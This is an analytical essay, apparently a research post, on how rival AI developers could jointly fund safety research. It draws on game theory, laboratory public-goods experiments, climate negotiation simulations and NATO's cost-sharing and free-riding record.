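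The team also tried the mechanism in RICE-N, a larger model of the climate and the world economy. They described those results as "mixed and somewhat inconclusive" and chose not to use them as evidence. They suspect the cause was the learning algorithm supplied by the competition. Some programs had committed to larger emissions cuts than were worthwhile and had difficulty lowering those commitments, because they had to add a lower offer before removing the higher one, and adding it brought no immediate reward.

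The programs missed half the gain even in a game with two players and one obvious deal, although the algorithm may well be the cause, and company negotiators could discuss a deal before making offers. The simulations also assumed that everyone complied, so they didn't test whether the commitments would hold.

Repeated rounds may help parties find a good deal. In *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, Oechssler (2026) asks each party for two offers in every round, one to protect the current deal and another to propose a better one. For example, five developers that each pay 4 could all keep that offer and add an offer to pay 6 if the other four pay at least 24 in total. The fund can grow if all five add this offer; otherwise, the current deal stands. Oechssler proves that this process eventually reaches an efficient outcome even if no party knows what the others want,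 provided that the parties avoid offers that could leave them worse off than before. However, it may take a long time, and an efficient outcome can again include free riders.

A simpler conditional pledge has worked on a small scale. Oechssler and a colleague ran an appeal for Ukraine in which people promised to give X euros if at least X people promised that much, and it raised more than €60,000.

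### One rate for everyone

Members could also negotiate a single contribution rate that applies to everyone. This combines a fixed share with a conditional pledge, because the formula is the same for all members and no member has to follow it unless the others do.

Weitzman (2014), in *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?*, made the case for doing this in climate policy. When countries negotiate separate emissions quotas, each wants a lenient one for itself. When they negotiate a single carbon price, a country that argues for a lower price also gets less effort from everyone else. Weitzman called this a "countervailing force" against free riding. In the five-developer example, a developer that raises only its own payment by 1 gets back 0.4. If all five raise their payments by 1, each gets back 2, so every developer wants the common payment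 to be the full 10.

David MacKay, Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft put the principle into the title of a 2015 article, "Price carbon: I will if you will". One way to apply it is for each member to name a payment, and for everyone to pay the lowest one named. A developer that names 10 then never has to pay more than the others do. Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, in *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation*, also argue that a uniform price gives negotiators a natural point to agree on. (Schmidt and Ockenfels later tested a common commitment in the laboratory.)

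Members that value the fund differently want different contribution rates. Suppose three developers have the same revenue and value the fund at $60 \ln G$, $30 \ln G$ and $10 \ln G$, where $G$ is its size. If all three must pay the same amount, they want that amount to be 60, 30 and 10 respectively.

| How they set the common payment | Each pays | Size of fund |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest amount named | 10 | 30 |
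| Majority vote | 30 | 90 |
| Whatever is best for the group | 33.3 | 100 |

The vote comes close to the best result because the middle developer's valuation (30) is close to the average (33.3). Weitzman proved a general version of this for countries that vote by population.

But the vote doesn't give them a reason to join. Without a pact, the most interested developer would pay 60 alone. The least interested one would then get 40.9 without paying, compared with 15.0 under the majority vote. Even the middle developer, which gets the rate it wants, would have 105.0 with the pact and 122.8 without it. Weitzman (2017), in *On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon*, called it a "heroic assumption" that enough countries would accept such a vote, and thought that any agreement would also need ways to verify compliance and punish cheating.

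Under Weitzman's plan, each country keeps the money its carbon price raises, which is an advantage over a common fund. The nearest equivalent for developers would be a rule that each spends the same percentage of revenue on its own safety research and publishes the results. Companies might accept that more readily than paying into a fund, but they could also cheat much more easily, by relabelling product work as safety work.

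### Would anyone carry out the threat?

A conditional pledge combines a promise to pay if the others do with a threat not to pay if they don't. The threat is harder to make believable than the promise, which developers can back by handing the money to a third party that releases it once everyone has paid in.

In the earlier example, the large developer values the fund at $80 \ln G$ and the small one values it at $20 \ln G$. If the small developer joins an 80/20 fund of 100, it gets 72.1 after paying its share of 20. If it refuses and the large developer pays $x$ alone, the small one gets $20 \ln x$, which is less than 72.1 only if $x$ is below about 36.8. So the large developer has to convince the small one that it would pay less than 36.8 after a refusal. But the small developer knows that the large one would still pay 80 unless something bound it to pay less.

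The large developer would be taking a gamble by binding itself, since it would gain about 18 if the small developer gave in but lose about 19 by sticking to 36.8 if the small one refused. It would also have to limit all its safety spending, including its own research, because the small developer benefits from that research too. A company would find it very awkward to explain publicly why it had signed a contract to underfund safety.

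*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda on how people and AI systems could cooperate better, treats such commitment problems as a major cause of failed cooperation. It sorts commitments by whether one party can make them alone and whether they depend on what others do. A party can often bind itself unconditionally just by doing something hard to reverse. Conditional commitments can achieve more, but they are usually harder to make alone, probably because a party has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. Most conditional commitments that work in practice may therefore be contracts that several parties sign together. The agenda lists reputation, delegation to a trusted third party, contracts and secure hardware as ways to make a commitment hold.

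Software can enforce some of these commitments. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that move money automatically when a condition is met. Such a program could hold five deposits and release them only when all five had arrived. It couldn't verify that a developer had done the safety research it promised, because it can check a condition only if a reliable digital source supplies the data. It also couldn't stop the large developer from paying for safety work in some other way.

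A developer could avoid the problem by threatening only what it would do anyway, as in the earlier arrangement where the large developer pays for the first 80 units and the two split the rest 80/20. If the small developer refuses, the large developer stops at 80. The threat is completely believable, but the two developers gain only 2.3 between them.

Mechanisms that help rivals trust each other can also help them collude. The 2025 paper on Heitzig's mechanism shows how three competing firms could use it to cut their output jointly, which would raise prices. Competition authorities could reasonably be suspicious of a pact between AI developers, so the developers would do well to limit it to safety spending.

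### Checking, delay and vague conditions

If one member's payment depends on another's, a mistake about whether one has paid can stop the other from paying. Suppose five developers promise to do safety research in-house, and each year an auditor has a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting each of them for cheating. The chance of at least one false report is then 23 percent a year, and under an all-or-nothing pact each false report would release all five from their promises. Cash payments into a fund are much easier to check, which is a good reason to base the conditions on cash.

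Waiting for all five developers to sign can leave the group worse off than starting with three. A fund started now by three would give the whole group a gain of 30 a year, while a fund with all five would give 50. Over five years, waiting is worthwhile only if all five sign within two years. But the three can't simply start now and invite the others later, because once the fund is running, the others do better by staying out. A deadline would help if the developers believed the offer would really expire.

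Heitzig and colleagues reply that their approach could be faster than a treaty, because each country can pass its own law without waiting for a negotiation. Countries that act early also get to set the terms. Similarly, a developer that publishes a clear offer to match its rivals' contributions gives people inside those companies an argument for contributing, since each dollar their company pays would bring in more money from the developer.

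The conditions have to be specific, however. Heitzig and colleagues observe that few national pledges under the Paris climate agreement are conditional, and most of the conditions are too vague, or too hard to compare, to have much effect. A pledge such as "We will do our part if others make a similar effort" has the same weakness, because nobody can work out when the developer has to pay. Stating conditions in a common unit, such as dollars paid into the fund by a certain date, solves this, and later members have a reason to copy the unit that earlier ones chose.

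Conditional offers can also penalise a developer for having already contributed to safety work. Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge that countries which act unconditionally have less left to offer. A developer that expected negotiations next year might hold back some safety research this year to have more to bargain with.

### When a member leaves

An all-or-nothing pact can end for reasons other than free riding. A developer may go bankrupt, merge with another company or get a new chief executive who dislikes the fund. If each of the five developers has a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year, the pact has a 28 percent chance of lasting five years.

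Members can discourage free riding by reducing their payments rather than stopping them altogether. Suppose each of five developers pledges 10 if the others pay at least 40 in total, and otherwise 6 if they pay at least 18. If one leaves, the remaining four pay 6 each and the fund falls from 50 to 24. The developer that left gains 9.6, slightly less than the 10 it gained as a member, so it has no financial reason to leave. The remaining members still gain 3.6 each. If one of them also left, the other three would stop paying and it would gain nothing, so each of the four has a reason to keep paying.

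Heitzig and colleagues recommend offers that change gradually for a similar reason. A country that went into a recession could lower its offer, and the others' obligations would adjust without any new laws. This makes the agreement less likely to break down, but it lets a member that wants to pay less claim that its costs have risen. A fund could require a year's notice before any cut to give the others time to respond.

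The two-step pledge still has to bind the members that stay. If one developer leaves, each of the other four would get 6 by continuing to pay 10, but only 3.6 by cutting its payment to 6 as agreed. They would be tempted to keep paying 10, though less so than under an all-or-nothing pact, where carrying out the threat would leave them with nothing.

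## What laboratory experiments show

*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) reports that when people play games like the five-developer example for money, they usually start by paying 40 to 60 percent of what would be best for the group. Their payments then fall from round to round. A funding rule is useful if it raises payments above the starting level or stops the decline.

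### One number for everyone

*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) reports the closest test of these rules. At a laboratory in Munich, 500 people, most in their twenties, played in groups of four. The players differed in wealth and in how much they gained from a shared pot. The last three columns of the table follow from the payoffs. The final column assumes that the three remaining players agree on 80 each, the highest equal payment they can all make.

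| Player | Starts with | Most it can pay | Value of each unit in the pot | Result if nobody pays | Result if all pay 75 | Result if it alone stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 | 0.4 | 200 | 245 | 296 |
| B | 120 | 100 | 0.4 | 120 | 165 | 216 |
| C | 100 | 80 | 0.8 | 100 | 265 | 292 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 0.6 | 80 | 185 | 224 |

Each unit paid into the pot costs the payer 1 and is worth 2.2 to the four players together. Once the pot holds 300, a further unit is worth nothing to C and D and only 0.8 to the other two together, which is less than it costs. The best total is therefore 300, or 75 each if split equally. All four players gain if each pays 75, but each would gain more by paying nothing while the others paid.

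At the start of each round, the players decided separately whether to join the talks. Those who joined had three minutes to post proposals, and the screen showed what each proposal would earn them. They then made their commitments. All four players then paid into the pot, though anyone who had stayed out could pay any amount or nothing. The players met in new groups in each of the five rounds.

Schmidt and Ockenfels compared three negotiating rules. Under individual commitments, members promised only their own payment, as countries do in the Paris Agreement. Under what they call a complex common commitment, members negotiated a list of separate payments for each member, and the list became binding only if every member accepted it. Under a uniform common commitment, each member named a minimum payment, and the lowest became binding on all members.

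The next table gives the results. Promises and payments are percentages of the best level for the group, averaged over all players, including those who stayed out.

| | Individual | Separate payment for each | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unequal players, binding promises** | | | |
| Joined the talks | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Promised | 40 | 33 | 73 |
| Paid | 45 | 48 | 83 |
| **Unequal players, promises not binding** | | | |
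| Joined the talks | 83 | 89 | 87 |
| Promised | 65 | 25 | 78 |
| Paid | 34 | 34 | 52 |
| **Equal players, binding promises** | | | |
| Joined the talks | 83 | 74 | 63 |
| Paid | 41 | 58 | 57 |

With unequal players and binding promises, the uniform rule raised nearly twice as much as either alternative, and about as many people joined as under individual commitments. Schmidt and Ockenfels attribute this mainly to the incentive Weitzman described, in which a member that accepts a higher payment also gets higher payments from everyone else. When all four players joined, they committed to 96 percent of the best level.

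When members negotiated a separate payment for each member, only 43 percent of the talks produced a deal, although the deals they did reach achieved 87 percent of the best level. Members had three minutes to negotiate, but only 12.5 percent of participants said clearly afterwards that they had needed more time.

### Was it the formula or the condition?

Unlike individual commitments, the uniform rule sets everybody's payment with one number and makes each payment depend on what the others will accept. The separate-payments rule was also conditional, because no member had to pay unless all of them agreed to the list of payments, but it raised hardly any more money than individual commitments did. Among unequal players, then, making payments conditional achieved little while they still had to bargain over who paid what.

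Equal players could make an obvious deal, with each paying the same amount. They paid 58 percent of the best level under the separate-payments rule and 41 percent under individual commitments, so the condition did help them. A formula might give unequal developers the obvious deal they would otherwise lack.

Schmidt and Ockenfels conclude that the uniform rule did better than separate payments among unequal players mainly because there was no obvious deal. That explains only part of the change when the players were equal. Payments under the separate-payments rule rose by 10 points, but those under the uniform rule fell by 26, and only 63 percent of players joined.

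Barrett's theory of stable coalitions may explain why so few did. In the equal version, each unit in the pot was worth 0.55 to every player, so two members were enough to make paying worthwhile, and a third could leave without ending the agreement. In the unequal version, A and B got 0.4 per unit, so paying was worthwhile for them only with three members. Purely selfish players would have stopped at two members in the equal version and at two or three in the unequal one. In both versions, people joined more often than that, but they were less willing to join when the agreement could survive without them. A fund among developers of similar size might therefore have more trouble getting them to join than one among unequal developers.

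### Promises that nobody enforces

People promised more when they didn't have to keep their word. Without enforcement, promises under individual commitments rose from 40 to 65 percent of the best level, while payments fell from 45 to 34 percent. Payments under the uniform rule fell further, from 83 to 52 percent, but that was still more than people paid under either of the other rules even with enforcement.

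A selfish player would have paid nothing in any of these unenforced games. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that many people keep a promise, at least in part, even when they would earn more by breaking it. Company managers answer to investors, so they may find it harder to justify keeping an expensive promise that nobody can enforce.

Under the Paris agreement, countries also review one another's pledges, in the hope that scrutiny will lead them to do more. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this "pledge and review" process in a 2016 experiment and found that pledges did not increase contributions over time, according to *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022). A safety fund that only published each developer's pledge could well have the same problem.

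### A day of bargaining between countries

The Munich players never met and didn't know the game was related to climate policy. Hofmann and colleagues made the negotiations more realistic by working with student clubs that simulate United Nations conferences. At six universities in Germany and Switzerland, 120 students prepared for almost eight hours on average, then spent about seven hours representing ten parties, including China, the European Union and Saudi Arabia.

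Each university ran two committees at the same time. In one, delegates agreed on a non-binding world target, and each then chose a binding emissions cut for their own country. In the other, delegates negotiated a single carbon price that would bind every country supporting it. A resolution needed five of the ten votes. Hofmann and colleagues assumed that any country rejecting it would let its emissions rise by 40 percent.

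The committees that negotiated a carbon price cut emissions by an average of about 20 percent over the three target years, while the other committees cut them by about 5 percent. With only six committees of each kind, the overall difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.16$), though the difference for 2050 alone was.

More surprisingly, 93 percent of countries supported the carbon-price resolutions, compared with 80 percent for those based on individual commitments. Hofmann and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a country could support individual commitments and then promise almost nothing. But the American delegates voted against five of the six individual-commitment resolutions, and the Russian and Saudi delegates voted against three each, often to make the point that climate action harmed their national interests.

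In the carbon-price committees, these same countries offered to vote for the resolution if the others accepted a lower price, and this often worked. Hofmann and colleagues think that the rest would probably have agreed on a much higher price without them, so the committees gained some of the extra participation by accepting a weaker commitment.

The keenest countries (the European Union, Japan, Canada and Australia) also made smaller cuts under the common price than when they chose their own. Some of them announced that they would do more than the common price required, but the experiment didn't count these extra efforts. A uniform rule for AI safety should let developers pay more than the minimum.

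The participation figures need some caution because the higher support in the carbon-price committees may owe as much to a penalty for outsiders as to the uniform price. Delegates in those committees knew that the price came with a border tax, which would make it costly for exporters such as Russia and Saudi Arabia to stay outside. The other committees had no such tax, and a safety fund would have no similar penalty unless its members created one.

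### Which formula unequal players accept

*The impact of burden sharing rules* (Kesternich, Lange and Sturm, 2014) tested several ways to divide a bill other than charging everyone the same amount. The 336 participants were students in Magdeburg, Germany. They played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, and each player received 20 tokens a round. Each token put into a shared pot was worth 0.7 to two of the players and 0.3 to the other two.

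Before paying, each player proposed a minimum payment, and the lowest proposal became binding. Players could pay more than the minimum. Nobody could leave the group, but any player could cancel the minimum by proposing zero. Under one rule, everyone owed the same minimum, and under another, the high-benefit pair and the low-benefit pair each set their own. A third rule divided the required payments so that all four players ended up with the same payoff.

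The equal-payoff rule divides the gain equally. One token costs 1 and is worth 2 to the group, so each player should end up 0.25 better off. High-benefit players therefore pay 0.45 of each token ($0.7 - 0.25$) and low-benefit players pay 0.05 ($0.3 - 0.25$). Lindahl shares, which are proportional to benefits, would be 0.35 and 0.15, so high-benefit players pay even more under the equal-payoff rule.

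The table shows the average payments and earnings per round in the last five rounds.

| Rule | Payment, all players | Payment, low-benefit | Payment, high-benefit | Earnings, low-benefit | Earnings, high-benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 3.9 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 22.7 | 25.1 |
| Equal payments | 6.4 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 21.9 | 30.9 |
| Separate minimums | 6.8 | 3.7 | 9.9 | 24.5 | 29.1 |
| Equal payoffs | 9.9 | 3.4 | 16.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |

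In theory, the equal-payoff rule produces a smaller pot than full contribution, which would raise 80 tokens from the four players. Under equal payoffs, low-benefit players have no reason to let the pot grow beyond about 44 tokens, because by then the high-benefit players have contributed everything they have.

But full payment would leave a high-benefit player with 56 and a low-benefit player with 24, only 4 more than if nobody paid. Kesternich and colleagues expected some low-benefit players to propose less to limit this gap. In practice, low-benefit players earned slightly less under equal payments than with no minimum, so they might well have stayed out if they could.

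High-benefit players also held their groups back. Under equal payments, low-benefit players proposed a minimum of 9.8 tokens on average, and high-benefit players proposed 10.6. Only the lowest of the four proposals counted, so one cautious player was enough to keep the binding minimum low, and it averaged 4.2 tokens.

The rule with separate minimums resembles a pact among the most interested members. If both high-benefit players pay one token, each gets back 1.4, so selfish players would agree to pay all 20. In the experiment, high-benefit players paid only about half of that. They paid 16.4 under the equal-payoff rule, although the low-benefit players gave roughly the same small amount under both rules. High-benefit players may have paid more because the equal-payoff rule guaranteed that the others' payments would rise with their own. This supports asking small developers for a modest share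 that grows with the fund, rather than leaving them out.

In *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision*, Keser, Markstädter and Schmidt (2017) set compulsory minimum contributions for players who had different amounts of money. The minimum was either the same sum for everyone, the same percentage of wealth, or a percentage that rose with wealth. Minimums could increase average contributions, especially when the percentage rose with wealth. Because the payments were compulsory, the experiment does not show whether rich players would have joined a fund that charged them the most.

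A recent experiment with pairs of players also suggests that asking rich and poor for the same sum is a problem. In Bayle and Willinger (2025), *Efficiency of the Minimum Approval Mechanism with heterogeneous players*, each player proposed their own payment. If both approved, they paid what they had proposed; otherwise, both paid the lower amount. This rule increased contributions, but by less than the theory predicted, and even a small gap in wealth weakened its effect considerably. Rich and poor players both thought that the rich should pay more. The comparison with equally wealthy pairs is uncertain, however, because only 12 of the 330 participants played under the approval rule with equal wealth.

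### Choosing the formula, and refusing to join

Members of a real fund would have to choose the formula themselves, and they would prefer different ones. *Voting for Burden Sharing Rules in Public Goods Games* (Gallier, Kesternich and Sturm, 2017) let groups vote on how to divide the bill. Most groups agreed on a rule despite their differences. In groups that couldn't agree, cooperation collapsed, and they ended up worse off than groups that had to rely on voluntary payments from the start. Still, people who took part in a vote earned more on average than people in the purely voluntary groups.

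The approval rule may not work reliably if it requires only a majority. Bayle and Willinger describe 2024 experiments by Yao and colleagues that extended the rule to three players. It worked well when all three had to approve, but less reliably when two were enough. However, requiring unanimity can make negotiations fail, as happened in Munich.

Letting unwilling members stay out can help when the lowest proposal binds everyone. Hofmann and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Dannenberg and co-authors in which everyone had to take part. About 60 percent of the groups raised their minimum over time nearly to the best level, but the rest kept it low throughout. Hofmann and colleagues suspect that forced participation kept these minimums low, because one unwilling player could hold down everyone's payment. In Munich, where such players could stay out, those who joined the uniform negotiations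 committed to 89 percent of the best level.

People may also refuse to set up a fund that lets others free-ride. In an experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues (2009; also summarised by Hofmann and colleagues), players could vote for an institution that made its members pay in full and left outsiders free to pay nothing. Groups set one up in about half of cases, and most of these institutions included everyone. Barrett's model predicts fewer members, since they should go ahead once there are enough of them to benefit. Perhaps some players preferred no institution to one that let others benefit for free. If negotiators for AI developers felt the same way, a threat to abandon the fund unless everyone joined would be more credible than the theory suggests.

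### Offers to pay if others do

Reischmann tested conditional pledges in a game very similar to the five-developer example. In each of 20 rounds, five players could contribute 10 points or nothing, and each contribution gave every player 6 points, compared with 4 in the example. In some groups, each player chose whether to contribute. In other groups, each player stated how many other players had to contribute before they would, and a computer selected the largest set of contributors that met everyone's condition.

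The groups with conditional offers started at about the same level as the others, but their payments didn't decline. Over the last ten rounds, players paid 93 percent of the time with conditional offers and 60 percent without. In the last four rounds, at least four of the five players paid in every group that used conditional offers. The payment was 10 points under both rules, so the condition must have caused the difference. This is stronger evidence for conditional pledges than the Munich results, where the method of setting the amount also changed.

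In a harder version, each player had a 20 percent chance of gaining nothing from the fund, and nobody knew the others' situation. Players who gained nothing almost never paid. Among the rest, payment rates in the late rounds were 81 percent with conditional offers and 53 percent without. But cooperation under conditional offers broke down in the final rounds, when some players tried to free ride. If more than one did, the others' conditions were no longer met and usually everyone stopped paying.

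As with Heitzig's mechanism, a stable outcome can still include a free rider. If all five players contribute, each ends the round with 30 points. If only four contribute, they end with 24 points each and the fifth ends with 34.

The theory behind the mechanism assumes that players avoid offers that could leave them worse off than the current deal. The published version of the study, *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018), reports that all the stable outcomes matched the theory's prediction. However, in Reischmann's earlier paper, players followed the assumed pattern in only 41 percent of choices in the basic version and 53 percent in the harder one. The mechanism seems to work even though people don't reason exactly as the theory assumes.

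In practice, developers would want to choose how much to pay. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022) let players make offers of the form "I will pay $x$ if the total reaches $y$". According to the working-paper version, almost 80 percent of outcomes were efficient when players knew one another's payoffs. The figure was 92 percent in the simpler game, where players could only pay 10 or nothing. Developers may likewise find it somewhat harder to reach a good deal when they have more freedom to choose how much to pay.

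### How far the results apply to AI developers

The groups were about the right size, since the number of frontier developers is also small. The table compares the main experiments.

| Study | Group size | Unequal players? | Binding promises? | Could players stay out? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Ockenfels | 4 | Yes, with an equal control group | Tested both ways | Yes | A uniform commitment raised the most money among unequal players |
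| Hofmann and colleagues | 10 | Yes | Yes, by assumption | Yes, but outsiders faced a border tax under the carbon price | A uniform price won more support and produced larger cuts by 2050 |
| Kesternich and colleagues | 4 | Yes, in benefits | Yes | No, but anyone could propose a minimum of zero | Equal payoffs raised more than equal payments |
| Reischmann | 5 | In one version | Yes | They could refuse to pay | Conditional offers stopped the usual decline in payments |
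| Bayle and Willinger | 2 | Yes, in wealth | Yes | No, but either could propose zero | The approval rule helped, but less than predicted |

No experiment in the table directly compares a percentage-of-revenue formula with conditional pledges of freely chosen size. Reischmann's players all faced the same fixed payment, and the uniform commitment in Munich was partly conditional. The results therefore support combining a simple formula with a condition more clearly than they support using either alone.

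The stakes were small. In the Munich experiment, player A could gain 51 points, or about €4, by staying out of a full agreement, and this was paid only if the computer picked that round for payment. In Reischmann's game, contributing cost a player a net 4 points, or 10 cents. Most participants were students deciding for themselves. People who are generous with a few euros may be much less generous with a company's budget.

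The computer also enforced binding promises by collecting the exact amount, so players could not pay late or relabel product research as safety work. For a fund without a reliable way to collect, the 52 percent that unequal players paid under the uniform rule without enforcement is a better guide than the 83 percent they paid with enforcement.

The experiments provide little evidence on whether members would stay for years. In Munich, players joined a new group each round, so nobody had to decide whether to leave an established fund. One of Schmidt and Ockenfels's statistical analyses shows participation falling by about 2 percentage points a round, although their main text reports no trend.

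Finally, none of the players were business rivals, so paying into the pot didn't put them at a competitive disadvantage. AI developers would probably be less willing to join and pay than the people in these experiments.

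## The record of military alliances

NATO, the defence alliance of 32 European and North American countries, shares its costs in two ways. Members pay agreed percentages of a common budget for things they use together. They also pay for their own armed forces, and since 2014 their leaders have set targets for that spending as a percentage of GDP. Like fixed shares, these targets are proportional, but they are political promises with no legal force. NATO therefore bills members under only one of the two formulas, though both apply to the same countries in the same years.

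### A small fund with agreed shares

NATO's common budget is about €5.3 billion in 2026, according to Full Fact's *How much does the US contribute to NATO?*. The budget pays for NATO's headquarters, operations, air and naval bases, and satellite communications. The United States and Germany each owe 14.9 percent of it, down from 15.9 percent in 2025, and Britain owes 10.3 percent.

NATO bases these shares on national income, but they aren't proportional to it. The United States has a little over half of the members' combined GDP, so it would pay about €2.7 billion under a proportional scale instead of €790 million. The other members may accept this because the United States spends so much on its own forces. A safety fund might also have to charge its largest developer less than a proportional share, to get it to join or to stop it from controlling the budget.

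The low share gives the United States a reason to want a bigger fund, because the other members add €5.70 for every euro it pays in. Schelling saw this matching effect in fixed percentages. The fund has grown quickly. It was about €4.6 billion in 2025, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), and in July 2026 members approved up to €6.5 billion for 2027 (NATO, 2026).

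NATO members' own defence spending comes to about $1.5 trillion a year, so the common budget is less than half a percent of the total. Rich and unequal members can evidently agree on a contribution scale for modest sums, but NATO's budget is much weaker evidence that they would accept one for sums large enough to change their plans.

In June 2026 the United States threatened to make even this payment conditional. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said that if other allies "do not spend with urgency, our dues contributions will go down", according to the German broadcaster DW. The dues at stake are tiny compared with the extra defence spending Hegseth wanted. Raising European and Canadian defence spending from its current 2.5 percent of GDP to 3.5 percent would cost those countries roughly $240 billion a year, while they could replace the whole American share of the common budget by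 paying 17.5 percent more into it. Still, the episode shows that a large member can threaten to withhold its fixed share to get what it wants from the others if nobody can make it pay.

### Targets without a bill

NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 that each country should spend 2 percent of GDP on defence. Eight years later, almost none did. At a summit in Wales in 2014, a few months after Russia annexed Crimea, heads of government adopted the same target but promised only to "aim to move towards" it by 2024 (Congressional Research Service, *NATO*, 2026). They also agreed to spend at least 20 percent of their defence budgets on equipment.

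The table leaves out Iceland, which has no armed forces. The figures for 2014 and 2022 come from CSIS, and the later ones from *Defence Spending* (2026) by ICDS, an Estonian think tank.

| Year | Members that spent at least 2 percent | Members counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 27 |
| 2022 | 7 | 29 |
| 2025 | 28 | 31 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 30 | 31 |

NATO first estimated that all 31 members had reached the 2 percent target in 2025. Ten had reported between 2.00 and 2.05 percent, according to DW. When NATO replaced the countries' spending plans with their actual spending, three of those ten had missed the target: Czechia (1.86 percent), Slovenia (1.57) and Albania (1.48). ICDS counts another 12 countries that only just met it.

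So the target may have worked as a ceiling as well as a floor. If a safety fund asked each developer for 1 percent of revenue, several would probably pay exactly 1 percent, including some that would otherwise have paid more. Auditors would also need to check the actual payments, because Albania's first figure was too high by about half a percent of GDP.

A percentage target also depends on what counts towards it. Since 1963, NATO has used a common definition of defence spending, set out in NATO (2026). It includes pensions for retired soldiers, for example, but not civil defence. A country could therefore get closer to 2 percent by paying higher pensions, without becoming any better defended. The equipment target limits this. Only eight countries met it in 2014, but all except Norway are expected to in 2026. A safety fund could similarly require members to spend a minimum part of their share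 on, for example, published research or outside testing.

### The 5 percent target

In June 2025, at a summit in The Hague, the allies agreed to spend 5 percent of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5 percent is for core defence, and up to 1.5 percent is for related purposes such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks. Unlike in Wales, they also agreed to submit annual plans for reaching the target, and they will review it in 2029.

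Five countries should pass 3.5 percent in 2026, according to ICDS. Poland and the three Baltic states will each spend more than 4.6 percent, with Lithuania highest at 5.33, and Greece will barely exceed 3.5. Germany plans to reach it in 2029. Spain negotiated an exemption. In July 2026 Italy and Britain still had no plan to meet the target, according to the Congressional Research Service. Britain has since promised 3 percent by 2030, which NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, welcomed in November (The Brussels Times, *Rutte calls for stronger Atlantic Alliance amid UK's defence spending pledge*, 2026). Later that month he was still urging the slower countries to draw up a "credible" path to 5 percent (Infobae, *Rutte insta a aliados a intentar alcanzar el objetivo del 5 %*, 2026).

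The 1.5 percent part is easier to meet and harder to check. NATO expects 17 allies to reach it in 2026, according to its *Defence Investment Update* (2026), but ICDS notes that the official spending figures leave this category out. Governments build roads, bridges and data networks anyway and may be able to count some of them as defence, much as a developer could relabel product work as safety work.

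With nine years left, it's too early to call the target a success or a failure. Joining was easy because the deadline was distant and nobody could enforce the promise, but Spain still stayed out.

### Do small allies ride free?

Olson and Zeckhauser predicted that in an alliance without a binding formula, large members would pay more than their proportional share. They tested this using 1964 data for 14 NATO members. Countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage of their national income on defence, with a rank correlation of about 0.49.

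Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, object that this correlation doesn't show free riding. The United States had troops in about 150 countries and most of the world's aircraft carriers, while Denmark had few interests outside its own region. The United States would therefore have spent a larger part of its income on defence even if Denmark had paid its full share of the common effort.

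To get around this problem, Plümper and Neumayer studied the growth of defence budgets between 1956 and 1988. For each of the smaller allies, they estimated how much its budget grew when the American one did, and how much it grew when Soviet spending rose faster than American spending. They called a country a free rider if these two responses added up to less than 1. For example, an ally whose budget grew by 0.3 percent for each 1 percent of American growth, and by 0.2 percent for each 1 percent of extra Soviet growth, would score 0.5 and count as a free rider.

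By this measure the vast majority of the smaller allies were free riders. But the smallest did not free ride more than the middle-sized ones, which contradicts the second half of the theory. Geography mattered more than size. When Plümper and Neumayer excluded Portugal as an outlier, they found that countries free rode less if they bordered the Soviet bloc or lay within 150 miles of it by sea, and more if their capitals were further from Moscow.

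Counting any score below 1 as free riding is rather harsh. Some of the growth in American military spending in those years paid for the Vietnam War, and a European country that didn't match it wasn't necessarily neglecting the defence of Europe. A country could also raise its budget every time the United States did and still score below 1. The simple version of the theory predicts that small allies actually cut their spending when the largest one spends more. Plümper and Neumayer cite work by the political scientist Glenn Palmer showing that allies who bargain repeatedly would raise their spending when the largest member does, but less than proportionally.

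In one respect, size matters less for five AI developers sharing a fund than for NATO members, because everyone would notice if any one developer halved its payment. By contrast, if Denmark had halved its military budget during the Cold War, the alliance's total would have fallen by less than half a percent, and nobody's safety would have changed much.

Results for more recent years are mixed. Sandler's joint-product model predicts less free riding when more of the benefits go only to those who pay. Sandler and Shimizu (2014) found that the larger, richer allies were again carrying a disproportionate burden towards the end of the period they studied, 1999 to 2010. Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen (2023) found that small allies still rode free between 2009 and 2019, but less than the theory predicts. They attribute this to selective incentives, which are rewards that go only to members that contribute,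 and also find that countries with exposed borders spend more.

Free riding may also take time to develop. The preprint *Free Riding Reconsidered* finds that free riding among NATO members has a larger effect in the long run than in the short run, and that earlier models didn't show this because they didn't properly account for spending in previous years. A safety fund could therefore see less free riding in its first few years than later.

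Some apparent free riders may have contributed in ways other than spending. Lanoszka argues in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that European countries gave up the option of building their own nuclear weapons as part of a Cold War bargain with the United States. If so, their low military budgets were partly something the United States had agreed to. Similarly, a developer that gave outside testers early access to its models, or shared its research before rivals did, might deserve credit that a table of cash payments would leave out.

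### Did the Wales pledge change anything?

NATO's 2006 guideline is a useful baseline for the Wales pledge because it set the same target, 2% of GDP, and was equally unenforceable. Only three countries met it in 2014, so a formula alone wasn't enough to get most members to comply. But Russia annexed Crimea in the same year as the Wales pledge, so comparing spending before and after 2014 can't separate the effect of the pledge from that of the annexation.

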